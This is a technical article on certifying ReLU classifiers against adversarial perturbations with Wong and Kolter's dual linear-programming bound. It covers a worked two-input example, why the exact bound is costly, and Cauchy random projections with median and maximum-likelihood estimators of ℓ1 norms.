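# Random Cauchy projections for dual linear-programming certification of neural networks

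## Certifying a network with a linear program and its dual

Dual linear-programming certification is a way to prove that a neural network classifier gives the same answer for every input close to a given one. The method replaces the network with a linear program (the minimisation of a linear function under linear constraints) and bounds that program's value from below using its dual, a companion program whose every feasible point gives a valid bound. Wong and Kolter (2018), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, developed the method for networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Two terms of their bound take a lot of computation when inputs are large and layers are wide. Wong, Metzen and colleagues (2018), in *Scaling provable adversarial defenses*, estimated those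 terms from a fixed number of random vectors with Cauchy-distributed entries.

Certification addresses the problem of adversarial perturbations, which are changes to an input, often too small for a person to notice, that make a classifier answer wrongly. Wong and Kolter trained an ordinary convolutional network on MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits, and it misread 1.07% of the test images. They then attacked it with projected gradient descent, which raises the network's loss in small steps and returns the image to the allowed region after each one. The attack could shift every pixel by up to 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the error rose to 81.68%. Newer models that handle images and text together have the same weakness, and *T-VSS* (2026), a paper on defending them, describes such perturbations as a major obstacle to reliable deployment.

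A failed attack doesn't prove that a network is robust, since a stronger attack may succeed. Wong and Kolter recall that attackers broke many of the defences submitted to one machine-learning conference before its reviewers had finished. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation up to a given size changes the predicted class of a given input. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) notes that deciding exactly whether this is true is NP-complete for ReLU networks. The exact solver Reluplex can need several hours for a network of 300 neurons with five inputs and five outputs. Methods for larger networks therefore compute only a lower bound on how safe the network is.

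### The worst-case margin

Take a network of L layers, counting the input as layer 1. Starting from z₁ = x, it computes

ẑᵢ₊₁ = Wᵢzᵢ + bᵢ and zᵢ = max(ẑᵢ, 0),

where Wᵢ is a matrix of weights (a convolution also counts as one), bᵢ is a vector of biases, and the hat marks a unit's value before its ReLU. The last layer has no ReLU. Its outputs are the logits, one score per class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score.

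The attacker may replace the input x with any x′ that differs from it by at most ε in each coordinate. These points form a cube of side 2ε centred on x, called an ℓ∞ ball, and ε is the perturbation radius. Let y be the true class and t a rival. The margin between them is the score of y minus the score of t, which equals c·z, where z is the vector of logits and c has +1 in position y, −1 in position t and zeros elsewhere. If the minimum of c·z over the ball is positive, no allowed perturbation can raise the score of t above that of y. A certificate needs this for every rival, so a digit classifier with ten classes has nine minimisations to bound for each image.

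The minimisation is hard because the set of logits that the perturbed inputs can reach, which Wong and Kolter call the adversarial polytope, is generally not convex for a network with hidden layers. Gradient descent can therefore stop at a local minimum that is not the worst case.

### Relaxing the ReLU

Suppose that lower and upper limits ℓ and u are known for a unit's value before its ReLU, valid over all allowed perturbations. These are the unit's activation bounds. If both are positive the ReLU does nothing, and z = ẑ. If both are negative the output is always zero. Either way the unit is linear over the ball and needs no approximation. The trouble comes from crossing units, those with ℓ < 0 < u. For a crossing unit the method replaces the equation z = max(ẑ, 0) by three inequalities:

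z ≥ 0, z ≥ ẑ, (u − ℓ)z ≤ u(ẑ − ℓ).

On a plot of z against ẑ, these constraints enclose a triangle with corners (ℓ, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). The graph of the ReLU forms the two lower sides, and the line joining its endpoints forms the upper one. No smaller convex region contains the graph. The approximation is worst at ẑ = 0, where the real unit outputs 0 but the relaxed one can output anything up to −uℓ/(u − ℓ). Ehlers had used the same triangle in 2017 as one step in an exact combinatorial solver.

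With this replacement every constraint is linear: the cube around x, the equations of the layers, and the three inequalities for each crossing unit. Minimising c·z under these constraints is therefore a linear program. Every run of the network on an allowed input still satisfies them, so the program's minimum is at most the true worst-case margin. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, states as a theorem that if the relaxed problem proves the margins against all wrong classes positive, the original network is certified. The converse fails because a negative minimum may come from a point inside some triangle that no real input produces.

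### From the linear program to a dual network

A standard solver would need one variable per activation and would have to run again for each image and each rival class. Wong and Kolter avoid the solver by using the dual.

The principle is old and short. Attach a multiplier to every constraint, and require the multipliers of inequalities to be nonnegative. Add to the objective each multiplier times the amount by which its constraint fails. At a point that satisfies the constraints the added terms are zero or negative, so the sum lies at or below the objective. Now minimise the sum over all values of the variables, including values that break the constraints. The result cannot exceed the program's minimum, whatever the multipliers were. This is weak duality, and here it gives the chain

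dual value ≤ minimum of the linear program ≤ true worst-case margin.

One set of multipliers with a positive dual value is thus a complete proof. *AI-Assisted Discovery of Convex Relaxations via Dual Agents* (2026), which uses the same method on problems outside neural networks, points out that anyone can check the multipliers and evaluate the dual value without trusting the solver that found them. Salman and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the best dual value equals the minimum of the linear program, so moving to the dual loses nothing in principle.

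The dual of this particular program has a convenient form, which Wong (2020), in *Provable, structured, and efficient methods for robustness of deep networks*, writes out in full. Consider one crossing unit. Let μ be the multiplier of z ≥ 0, τ that of z ≥ ẑ, and λ that of the upper line. Let ν be the multiplier of the equation that defines the unit's ẑ, and let ν̂ be the unit's entry in Wᵀν, computed from the multipliers of the next layer. The dual value is finite only if

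(u − ℓ)λ − μ − τ = ν̂ and ν = uλ − τ.

(The thesis prints μ instead of τ in the last equation. Differentiating with respect to ẑ gives τ, and the error only swaps the multipliers' names.) A relaxed unit cannot lie on the upper side of its triangle and on a lower side at once, except at a corner, so in an optimal solution either λ is zero or μ and τ are both zero. If ν̂ is positive, λ accounts for all of it and ν = ν̂·u/(u − ℓ). If ν̂ is negative, it is split between μ and τ, and ν = αν̂, where α is the fraction assigned to τ and can be any number from 0 to 1.

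These rules describe a network that runs from output to input. It starts from −c at the logits and multiplies by the transposed weight matrix of each layer in turn. Between layers it multiplies each entry by 0 for a unit that is always off, by 1 for a unit that is always on, and by u/(u − ℓ) or α for a crossing unit, depending on the sign. This is the dual network. It is almost the network that backpropagation uses to compute gradients, and every choice of the α's makes its output a feasible solution of the dual program. The corresponding dual value is

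J = −Σᵢ νᵢ₊₁·bᵢ − x·ν̂₁ − ε‖ν̂₁‖₁ + Σᵢ Σⱼ ℓᵢⱼ max(νᵢⱼ, 0),

where the inner sum in the last term runs over the crossing units j of hidden layer i.

The term −Σᵢ νᵢ₊₁·bᵢ is the biases' contribution to the margin. The term −x·ν̂₁ is the contribution of the unperturbed input, whose coordinates enter the bound with coefficients −ν̂₁. An attacker lowers the bound most by moving each coordinate the full distance ε against the sign of its coefficient. This lowers the bound by ε times the sum of the absolute coefficients, which gives the term −ε‖ν̂₁‖₁. (For an attacker limited in another ℓp norm, the dual norm replaces ℓ1.) The last term is the loss due to the relaxation. Since ℓ is negative for a crossing unit, each such unit with positive ν lowers the bound. If no unit crosses, the sum is empty, the network is linear over the whole ball, and J equals the true worst-case margin.

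### The fixed slope

Each α is free, and a verifier could search for the values that make J largest. Wong and Kolter instead set

α = u/(u − ℓ)

for every crossing unit. A unit then multiplies by the same number whatever the sign of ν̂, and the whole dual network becomes linear in c. Each hidden layer reduces to multiplication by a diagonal matrix Dᵢ with entries 0, 1 or u/(u − ℓ).

In the triangle picture, α is the slope of the lower bound z ≥ αẑ on the ReLU. It can take any value from 0 (horizontal) to 1 (diagonal), as *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) illustrates. The fixed choice of α makes the lower line parallel to the upper one, so the two enclose the ReLU in a strip of constant height. In *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) derived the same strip without duality. They bounded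 each ReLU between two parallel lines, substituted the bounds layer by layer, and found that their procedure coincided with Wong and Kolter's.

The choice is valid because any α between 0 and 1 is valid, but it is not always the best one. Wong and Kolter also support it with an argument from conjugate functions, which does not show that it is optimal. Salman and colleagues measured how much the bound improves when the linear program is solved in full and linear programs are also used to tighten the activation bounds. On a small MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, trained on adversarial examples, the fixed-slope bound left 71.34% of the test images misclassified or without a certificate at a perturbation radius of 0.1, and the full solution left 61.59%. The gap was much smaller when the same architecture had been trained with Wong and Kolter's own bound, with 18.32% for the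 fixed slope and 17.24% for the full solution.

Later verifiers made the slopes adjustable again. α-CROWN optimises them by gradient ascent while keeping the backward pass. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that this family of methods scales to millions of neurons. α,β-CROWN, a descendant of α-CROWN that adds a branching search, won the competition described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). Those tools optimise J, or something very close to it, but the random projections need the linearity that comes with the fixed slope.

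### Activation bounds, layer by layer

The dual network cannot run until ℓ and u are known for every hidden unit. The bound J can provide them because it holds for any linear function of a layer's values, not only for a margin between classes. When c selects a single unit, J is a lower limit on that unit's value, and when c is negated, −J is an upper limit.

The calculation starts at the first hidden layer, where no ReLU has yet intervened:

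ℓ₂ = W₁x + b₁ − εn and u₂ = W₁x + b₁ + εn,

where the vector n holds the ℓ1 norm of each row of W₁. These limits are exact. They determine which units of the first hidden layer cross and what their slopes are, and a dual network can then run from the second hidden layer back to the input. That run gives the activation bounds of the second hidden layer, which make the run for the third possible, and so on to the logits.

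Because of linearity, Wong and Kolter's algorithm can save work by storing the matrix products it has already formed and extending each by one factor, DᵢWᵢᵀ, when it reaches a new layer. It uses the same products for the lower and upper limits. Since the algorithm begins with W₁ᵀ and carries no minus sign from −c, its stored coefficients are the negatives of those in the formula for J, but the ℓ1 norms are the same.

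A simpler scheme would compute an interval for each unit and pass only the intervals to the next layer. Wong and Kolter compared this scheme with the relaxation on a random network with two inputs, two outputs and four hidden layers of 100 units. At ε = 0.05 the first output's true range is [1.81, 1.85]. The relaxed set follows this range closely, while interval passing gives [−11.68, 13.47]. Passing only intervals loses the information that all the units in a layer depend on the same input and cannot all take their extreme values together, whereas the dual network traces every quantity back to x.

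### A network with two inputs

A network small enough for pencil and paper shows all the parts at work. Its input is x = (0.2, 0.1), with perturbation radius ε = 0.2. It has two hidden units,

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂),

and its output is h₁ − h₂ + 0.7. Let this output be the margin between the true class and its only rival, so that c = 1. At the unperturbed input the hidden units give 0.1 and 0.3, and the margin is 0.5.

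Both rows of W₁ have ℓ1 norm 2, so a perturbation can move either sum by up to 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. The activation bounds are therefore [0.1 − 0.4, 0.1 + 0.4] = [−0.3, 0.5] for the first unit and [0.3 − 0.4, 0.3 + 0.4] = [−0.1, 0.7] for the second. Both intervals contain zero, and the units' slopes are 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and 0.7/0.8 = 0.875.

The dual network starts from −1. The output weights (1, −1) turn this into ν̂₂ = (−1, 1), and the slopes turn that into ν₂ = (−0.625, 0.875). Multiplying by the transpose of W₁ gives

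ν̂₁ = (−0.625 + 0.875, 0.625 + 0.875) = (0.25, 1.5).

The input coefficients are the negatives of these, (−0.25, −1.5), and their ℓ1 norm is 1.75. The terms of J are then as follows.

| Term | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Biases | −(−1) × 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Unperturbed input | −0.25 × 0.2 − 1.5 × 0.1 | −0.2 |
| Perturbation | −0.2 × 1.75 | −0.35 |
| Crossing units | −0.3 × 0 − 0.1 × 0.875 | −0.0875 |
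| Dual bound J | | 0.0625 |

The bound is positive, so no perturbation of up to 0.2 per coordinate changes the predicted class.

Direct substitution, as Weng and colleagues do it, confirms the number. Everywhere in the ball, the first hidden unit is at least 0.625(x₁ − x₂) and the second is at most 0.875(x₁ + x₂ + 0.1), so the margin is at least −0.25x₁ − 1.5x₂ + 0.6125. This bound is smallest at the corner (0.4, 0.3), where it equals −0.1 − 0.45 + 0.6125 = 0.0625.

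The example also has one free α, for the first hidden unit, because ν̂ is negative only there. The bound is J = 0.1α for α up to 0.875 and J = 0.35 − 0.3α beyond. At α = 0 the bound is 0, which does not prove a positive margin. The fixed slope 0.625 gives the 0.0625 found above. The best choice, α = 0.875, gives 0.0875, which is also the minimum of the linear program, reached at x = (0.3, 0.3). The network's true worst-case margin is slightly higher, at 0.1. At a radius of 0.24 the true margin is still 0.02, so the network is robust, but the fixed-slope bound drops to about −0.02 and cannot certify it.

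### Robust error and the training loss

The robust error is the share of test examples that the network misclassifies or that J fails to certify. It includes every example that an attacker could turn into an error, so it is an upper bound on the largest error that attacks within the radius can cause. Running an attack such as projected gradient descent gives a lower bound on the same quantity.

The true class is unknown when a network is in use, but the test still works with the predicted class instead. A system can flag every input whose bound is negative. It will raise some false alarms, but it will catch every adversarial example within the radius of an input the network classifies correctly.

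The bound is often useless for an ordinary network. The MNIST network with 1.07% test error had a robust error of 100% at ε = 0.1, meaning that no test image received a certificate. Wong and Kolter therefore use J in training. For each labelled example, they compute J against every other class at once. The value −J for class t is an upper limit on how far the score of t can rise above that of the true class, and it is zero for the true class. They feed the vector of −J values to the loss function in place of the logits. The result is an upper limit on the loss under the worst allowed perturbation, provided that the loss rises with the scores of the other classes and does not change when a constant is added to all the logits. Cross-entropy meets both conditions. Training minimises this limit by ordinary gradient descent. The gradient also passes through the activation bounds, so training adjusts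 the weights to tighten those bounds.

In the trained MNIST network, few units cross and the convolutional filters are sparse, which Wong and Kolter attribute to the ℓ1 term in J. The network's test error was 1.80%, projected gradient descent raised this to 4.11%, and the robust error was 5.82%. At most 1.71% of the test images were therefore neither misclassified under the attack nor covered by a certificate. Training with the bound reduced ordinary accuracy more on harder data. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images in the same format, it raised the test error from 9.36% to 21.73% and lowered the robust error from 100% to 34.53%.

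## Why the exact dual bound is expensive for large inputs and wide layers

Computing the dual bound J for a single margin takes little work, because one run of the dual network produces every entry of ν and ν̂₁, and summing absolute values adds almost nothing. Most of the computation goes into the activation bounds, which require J for every unit beyond the first hidden layer, and an image classifier with ten logits may have thousands of hidden units. *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (2021) describes the same imbalance in other verifiers, where these intermediate bounds easily become the bottleneck and are typically computed with a less demanding method than the output bounds.

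### Signed sums and absolute values

Wong and Kolter compute J for all the units of a layer together. The vector ν̂₁ then becomes a matrix with one row per input coordinate and one column per unit. For layer i + 1 it is, up to sign,

ν̂₁ = W₁ᵀD₂W₂ᵀ … DᵢWᵢᵀ.

The term x·ν̂₁ is a weighted sum of the rows of this matrix, and it can be computed without forming the matrix. Multiplying x by W₁ᵀ, then by D₂, and so on through the layers gives a single vector containing the sum for every unit. The bias terms are computed the same way, each starting at the layer where the bias enters. All of these terms can be combined in one vector, which is equivalent to running the original network once on x with each ReLU replaced by multiplication by its slope.

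This shortcut does not work for ‖ν̂₁‖₁ because the norm takes absolute values before summing. Sending a vector of ones through the layers gives the sum of each column, in which positive and negative entries cancel. In the two-input network of the previous section, the first hidden unit has weights 1 and −1, so the vector (1, 1) gives 0 for that unit, while the ℓ1 norm is 2.

Computing the norm exactly requires each entry separately. A vector with 1 in position p and zeros elsewhere picks out row p, so one such vector must pass through the layers for each input coordinate. Together these vectors form the identity matrix, which is why Wong and Kolter describe the step as a forward pass on an identity matrix. The small network needs two of them. The vector (1, 0) becomes (1, 1) at the hidden layer, (0.625, 0.875) after the slopes and −0.25 at the output. The vector (0, 1) becomes (−1, 1), then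 (−0.625, 0.875), then −1.5. The absolute values of the two outputs add up to the norm of 1.75 found earlier. The signed terms of J needed only one vector, x = (0.2, 0.1), which gives −0.2 at the output and 0.5 after adding the output bias of 0.7.

The last term of J, the sum of ℓ·max(ν, 0) over crossing units, has the same difficulty because the calculation must also take the positive part of each entry before adding. It starts a vector at each crossing unit, all of which are in earlier hidden layers, and sends that vector through the layers that follow. Units that do not cross need no vector.

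### Counting the vectors

Wong and Kolter's MNIST network takes images of 28 × 28 pixels, or 784 coordinates. Its two convolutional layers have 16 and 32 filters, and each halves the height and width of the image, which gives 16 × 14 × 14 = 3,136 units and then 32 × 7 × 7 = 1,568. A fully connected layer of 100 units follows. If every unit crosses, the exact bound takes

784 + 3,136 + 1,568 + 100 = 5,588

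vectors per image, where plain classification takes one. Those that start in later layers have fewer layers to pass through. Different images have different slopes, so the images in a minibatch cannot share their vectors after the first layer. Wong and Kolter trained with minibatches of 50, which makes 279,400 vectors for one training step in the worst case.

Running the dual network backwards from each hidden unit would avoid the identity matrix, since each backward run yields a whole column of ν̂₁. This needs one vector for every unit to be bounded after the first hidden layer, plus nine for the margins. Here that is 1,568 + 100 + 9 = 1,677 vectors, fewer than the 5,588 needed going forward. But each layer requires a new set of backward runs, whereas the forward vectors only have to be propagated through one more layer. The forward count also falls when few units cross, while the backward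 count stays the same.

The identity matrix grows with the image, regardless of the network. A CIFAR-10 image, which is 32 × 32 pixels in colour, has 3,072 coordinates. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, a common size for classifiers trained on the ImageNet photograph collection, has 150,528, so the exact bound would need that many vectors, plus those for the crossing units. If the first layer were as wide as the input, the resulting matrix would have 22.7 billion entries and take up about 91 gigabytes in single precision for one image. Wong and Kolter call their method "completely infeasible" at this scale.

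### Growth with width and depth

Suppose a network has dense layers of n units each, and every unit crosses zero. Each hidden layer then contributes n vectors, and each vector has n entries at every later layer. These vectors form an n × n matrix at each later layer, so doubling the width quadruples the memory.

The number of operations grows even faster. Sending one vector through a dense layer takes n² multiplications, so sending n of them takes n³. To bound a new layer, the algorithm must extend the stored matrices of all earlier layers, whose number grows with depth. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, put the total on the order of L²n³, compared with Ln² for an ordinary evaluation of the network. Computing the bound therefore takes about Ln times as many operations as classifying the image. Salman and colleagues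 find the same quadratic dependence on depth for the version that substitutes linear bounds layer by layer.

Wong and colleagues describe the computation time as quadratic in the number of hidden units, n, rather than cubic, because the count depends on the type of layer. In a convolutional layer with a fixed number of inputs per unit, one vector takes about n multiplications, so n vectors take about n².

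Measured times also rise steeply with depth. Weng and colleagues' *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* uses a layer-by-layer procedure that coincides with Wong and Kolter's. On one CPU core, the procedure took 156 milliseconds per image for an MNIST network with two layers of 1,024 units and 1.12 seconds, about seven times as long, for one with three such layers. Both times include a search for the largest radius that the bound can certify.

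Convolutional networks lose some of their usual advantage on graphics processors. A convolutional layer is compact because it applies the same small filter everywhere, and processors have fast routines for that operation. Zhang and colleagues note that no efficient routine multiplies two convolutions with a diagonal matrix between them. Programs must either unfold at least one of the filters into a full matrix or use sparse matrices, and both options use the hardware inefficiently. In the MNIST network, the filters cover 4 × 4 pixels, so each unit of the first layer depends on at most 16 of the 784 inputs. The unfolded matrix has about 2.5 million entries, at least 98% of them zero.

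### How many units cross in trained networks

The worst case assumes that every unit crosses, but this doesn't hold after training with the bound. Wong and Kolter examined the hidden layers of their robust MNIST network over the training images. On average, more than half of the units in the first layer were always off. In the second, more units were always on than always off, and in the third about 90% were always off. Only a small share of units crossed in each layer, which makes the bound tighter and easier to compute.

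*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) gives exact averages for this network and for three larger ones trained with the same kind of bound. The table adds the number of input coordinates to the paper's counts to show how many vectors the exact bound would need.

| Network and radius | Input coordinates | Hidden units | Crossing units | Vectors if all units cross | Vectors at the measured count |
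|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small, 0.1 | 784 | 4,804 | 121 | 5,588 | 905 |
| MNIST, large, 0.1 | 784 | 48,064 | 312 | 48,848 | 1,096 |
| CIFAR-10, small, 2/255 | 3,072 | 6,244 | 371 | 9,316 | 3,443 |
| CIFAR-10, residual, 8/255 | 3,072 | 107,496 | 1,906 | 110,568 | 4,978 |

(Wong and colleagues print 28,064 hidden units for the large MNIST network. The sizes of its layers add up to 48,064, the figure that Tjeng and colleagues use.)

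Only 2.5% of the units cross in the small MNIST network. The large one has ten times as many units but only 2.6 times as many crossing units. The identity matrix accounts for more than half of the vectors in all four networks, and for 87% of them in the small MNIST network. With so few crossing units, the amount of computation for the exact bound is closer to one forward pass per input coordinate than to the square of the width. This is far less than the worst case, but each MNIST image still requires about a thousand vectors, and larger images require more because the identity matrix has one vector per input coordinate.

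The dual bound would give higher counts than these, because its activation bounds are looser and straddle zero more often. Tjeng and colleagues solved linear programs to decide which units cross when simpler bounds could not, and they excluded perturbed pixels outside the valid range from 0 to 1. *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (2018) compares exact and looser counts for another MNIST network at radius 0.1. An exact verifier found 61, 185 and 32 crossing units in the three hidden layers. Passing plain intervals from layer to layer gave 61, 188 and 70, more than double the true number in the last layer. The dual bound is tighter than plain intervals, so it should overcount by less.

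The low number of crossing units results from training. When Tjeng and colleagues trained the small MNIST architecture on adversarial examples instead of the dual bound, 546 of its units (11%) crossed. When they enlarged the radius for Wong and Kolter's network, the number of crossing units rose sharply just beyond 0.102, close to the 0.1 used in training. Networks trained for larger radii also had few crossing units, but the one trained for a radius of 0.4, which had 173, misclassified 26% of the unperturbed test images. *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations* (2023) reports that more units cross during training when the radius is larger or the margin between the classes is smaller, both on CIFAR-10 and on artificial data. The exact bound therefore tends to need more computation on hard problems.

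Memory is a particular concern because there must be enough for the most demanding minibatch. The share of crossing units is still a standard measure in verification work. *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025) reports it alongside accuracy and verification time, and mentions that a network with 17 million parameters ran out of memory in fewer than ten cases because so many units crossed.

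### What exact training cost

Certification computes the bound once per test image, but training computes it for every image in every epoch, and backpropagation has to keep the intermediate matrices until it has computed the gradient. For the second hidden layer of the MNIST network, the matrix for the first layer's crossing units has up to 3,136 × 1,568 entries, about 4.9 million. In single precision, a minibatch of 50 images would need almost a gigabyte for this matrix alone if every unit crossed. Wong and colleagues recall that exact training of the network took gigabytes of memory, and in their later timing test the exact calculation ran out of memory on a single convolutional layer of roughly 50,000 units.

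Wong and Kolter needed about 5 hours to train the MNIST classifier for 100 epochs on one Titan X graphics processor, which is three minutes per epoch, or 3 milliseconds for each of the 60,000 training images. They estimated that this was two to three orders of magnitude slower than ordinary training, so an ordinary network of the same size would have taken three minutes or less for all 100 epochs. The vector counts are consistent with this estimate, since using 905 vectors in place of one is an increase of close to three orders of magnitude. Zhang and colleagues likewise say that bounds of this type can slow training by a factor of hundreds. Five hours was tolerable in 2018 for a network with fewer than 5,000 hidden units and small grey images, but it left little room for larger networks or images.

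Wong and Kolter called this the part of their method that scales worst and suggested several remedies: narrow bottleneck layers near the input, principal component analysis of the images, random projections, and other dual bounds. A linear bottleneck would help because only its few coordinates would have to pass separately through the rest of the network, but it would also discard part of the image and so change the classifier. Activation bounds that need less computation, such as plain intervals, would leave the classifier unchanged but loosen the relaxation. Wong and Kolter were optimistic about scaling because the computation for their bound, unlike that for exact solvers, does not grow combinatorially. They left the remedies to future work, and Wong and colleagues later applied random projections to the norms in J without changing the network or its relaxation.

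## Estimating an ℓ1 norm with random Cauchy vectors

Passing a vector R through the layers in place of the identity matrix gives the value v·R at each hidden unit, where v is that unit's column of the matrix ν̂₁. Wong and colleagues pass r random vectors through and estimate ‖v‖₁ for each unit from the r resulting dot products. The projection dimension r can stay the same however many entries v has. The distribution of R's entries determines whether so few dot products are enough to estimate an ℓ1 norm.

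### The Cauchy distribution and 1-stability

The standard Cauchy distribution has the density

f(z) = 1/(π(1 + z²)).

The tangent of an angle drawn uniformly between −90° and 90° has the standard Cauchy distribution, so it is easy to sample. Multiplying a standard Cauchy number by d > 0 gives a Cauchy number with scale d. The density is bell-shaped but has far heavier tails than a normal (Gaussian) density. About 6% of standard Cauchy numbers are larger than 10 in absolute value, which practically never happens with a standard normal number.

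The useful property is called 1-stability. If the entries of R are independent standard Cauchy numbers and v is a fixed vector, then v·R is a Cauchy number with scale ‖v‖₁. Li, Hastie and Church (2007), in *Nonlinear Estimators and Tail Bounds for Dimension Reduction in l1*, the paper from which Wong and colleagues took their estimator, derive this from characteristic functions. The characteristic function of a random number X is the expected value of exp(itX) as a function of t, and it determines the distribution completely. For a standard Cauchy number it is exp(−|t|), as the inverse Fourier transform confirms:

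(1/2π) ∫ exp(−|t|) exp(−itz) dt = (1/π) ∫₀^∞ exp(−t) cos(tz) dt = 1/(π(1 + z²)).

Multiplying an entry of R by vᵢ replaces t with vᵢt, and adding independent numbers multiplies their characteristic functions. The characteristic function of v·R is therefore

exp(−|v₁t|) · exp(−|v₂t|) · … = exp(−‖v‖₁|t|),

which belongs to a Cauchy number with scale ‖v‖₁. The absolute values have appeared in the exponent although the calculation of v·R was entirely linear. The argument does require R to be independent of v.

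In the two-input network of the first section, the coefficients ν̂₁ = (0.25, 1.5) have ℓ1 norm 1.75. If R₁ and R₂ are independent standard Cauchy numbers, then 0.25R₁ + 1.5R₂ has the same distribution as 1.75R₁.

If the entries of R were Gaussian, the projections would estimate the ℓ2 norm instead of the ℓ1 norm. A standard Gaussian has characteristic function exp(−t²/2), so the squares of v's entries add up in the exponent, and v·R is Gaussian with standard deviation ‖v‖₂, the Euclidean length of v. Wong and colleagues use Gaussian vectors when the attacker is limited to an ℓ2 ball, because the dual norm is then also ℓ2. For an ℓ∞ ball the dual norm is ℓ1, which Gaussian projections can't estimate. For example, a vector of 784 entries with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere has ℓ2 norm 1, and so does a vector of 784 entries all equal to 1/28. No number of Gaussian projections can tell them apart,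 but their ℓ1 norms are 1 and 28.

An even simpler method is to pick r input coordinates at random and scale up the sum of their absolute values. Li and colleagues object that this needs a very large r when a few entries are much bigger than the rest, and that large data sets are often sparse. With 50 coordinates sampled out of 784, the estimate for the vector with a single 1 would be zero about 94% of the time. Cauchy projections avoid this problem because the distribution of v·R depends only on ‖v‖₁.

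### Why the median works and the mean fails

The dot products s₁, …, sᵣ of v with r independent Cauchy vectors are independent draws from a Cauchy distribution with unknown scale d = ‖v‖₁. The task is to estimate d from these draws.

The probability that |s| is at most z is (2/π) arctan(z/d). This equals one half at z = d, so the median of |s| is the norm d. The same result follows from the angles, since the tangent lies between −1 and 1 for half of them. The median of |s₁|, …, |sᵣ| is therefore a natural estimate of d.

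The mean of |s| is infinite. Values of |s| up to a limit T contribute (d/π) ln(1 + T²/d²) to it, which grows without bound as T increases. The average of |s₁|, …, |sᵣ| therefore never settles as r grows, because occasional huge values pull it up. Averaging the signed values doesn't help either, because by 1-stability the average of r of them is again a Cauchy variable with scale d, so the average of a thousand values is as erratic as a single value.

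Suppose that five Cauchy vectors give the dot products −1.25, −0.05, 3.40, −2.10 and 21.05 with (0.25, 1.5). The median of the absolute values is 2.10 and their mean is 5.57, while the true norm is 1.75. Replacing 21.05 with 4 or 4,000 would not change the median. But with a perturbation radius of 0.2, the median's error of 0.35 lowers J by 0.07, which is enough to turn the example's bound of 0.0625 negative.

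### What the impossibility results exclude

The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma guarantees that a random projection of M points into a space of dimension proportional to log M nearly preserves all the ℓ2 distances between them. Brinkman and Charikar settled a long-open question in 2003 by showing that nothing similar is possible for ℓ1 distances. According to *Impossibility of dimension reduction in the nuclear norm* (2017), their proof used linear-programming duality, and others later found different proofs.

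A particularly short one is due to Lee and Naor (2004), in *Embedding the diamond graph in L_p and dimension reduction in L_1*. They start with a single edge of length 1 and replace it by a quadrilateral whose sides are half as long, so that the ends of the edge become opposite corners. They then do the same to each new edge, and so on for k rounds. The result is a graph whose number of points M grows exponentially with k, and whose shortest-path distances fit into an ℓ1 space up to a constant factor. In an ℓp space with p slightly above 1, an inequality limits how long the two diagonals of a quadrilateral can be compared with its sides. Adding up this inequality over all the quadrilaterals shows that any map of the graph into such a space distorts some distances by a factor of at least √(1 + (p − 1)k). An ℓ1 space of dimension r differs from the ℓp space with p = 1 + 1/ln r only by a constant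 factor. Lee and Naor conclude that a map with distortion K needs

r ≥ M^(C/K²)

for some constant C > 0, so the dimension grows as a power of M where the ℓ2 case needs only a logarithm. Positive results are scarce. *Metric dimension reduction* (2018), a survey, lists only one general improvement on the trivial dimension of M − 1, and it saves no more than a factor proportional to K.

The theorem applies to every map into a low-dimensional ℓ1 space, linear or not. It rules out the mean as an estimator because the average of |s₁|, …, |sᵣ| is the ℓ1 norm of the projected vector divided by r. If that average were accurate for the differences between all pairs of points, the projection would be a map that the theorem shows cannot exist.

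The median avoids the impossibility results because it isn't a norm. The vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) both have a median absolute value of 0, but their sum (1, 1, 0) has a median of 1, which violates the triangle inequality. Li and colleagues note that the impossibility results exclude accurate estimators that are also metrics, and that the projected values still contain enough information to recover each distance. Losing the triangle inequality is a problem in nearest-neighbour search, where many fast algorithms depend on it. The dual bound only multiplies each norm by ε and subtracts it, so it doesn't need the triangle inequality to hold in the projected space.

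### Three estimators

Li and colleagues compare the median with two other ways of estimating d. One is the geometric mean,

(|s₁| · |s₂| · … · |sᵣ|)^(1/r).

The logarithm of the geometric mean is the ordinary average of the values ln|s|. Unlike |s|, ln|s| has a finite mean, ln d, and a finite variance, π²/4, so averaging works. The expected value of |s|^λ is d^λ/cos(πλ/2) for any λ between −1 and 1. Taking λ = 1/r for each of the r factors, we find that the geometric mean is on average too large by a factor of 1/cosʳ(π/(2r)), so multiplying it by cosʳ(π/(2r)) removes the bias exactly.

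The maximum-likelihood estimate is the scale under which the observed values are most probable. It is the positive number d̂ that satisfies

Σⱼ d̂²/(sⱼ² + d̂²) = r/2.

Each term of the sum lies between 0 and 1, so a huge sⱼ contributes almost nothing. The equation has exactly one positive solution, and a few steps of Newton's method find it. The estimate is too large by about d/r on average, and multiplying it by 1 − 1/r removes most of this bias.

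| Estimator | Average excess before correction | Variance for large r | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | about π²d/(8r) | π²d²/(4r) | 81% |
| Geometric mean | about π²d/(8r) | π²d²/(4r) | 81% |
| Maximum likelihood | about d/r | 2d²/r | 100% |

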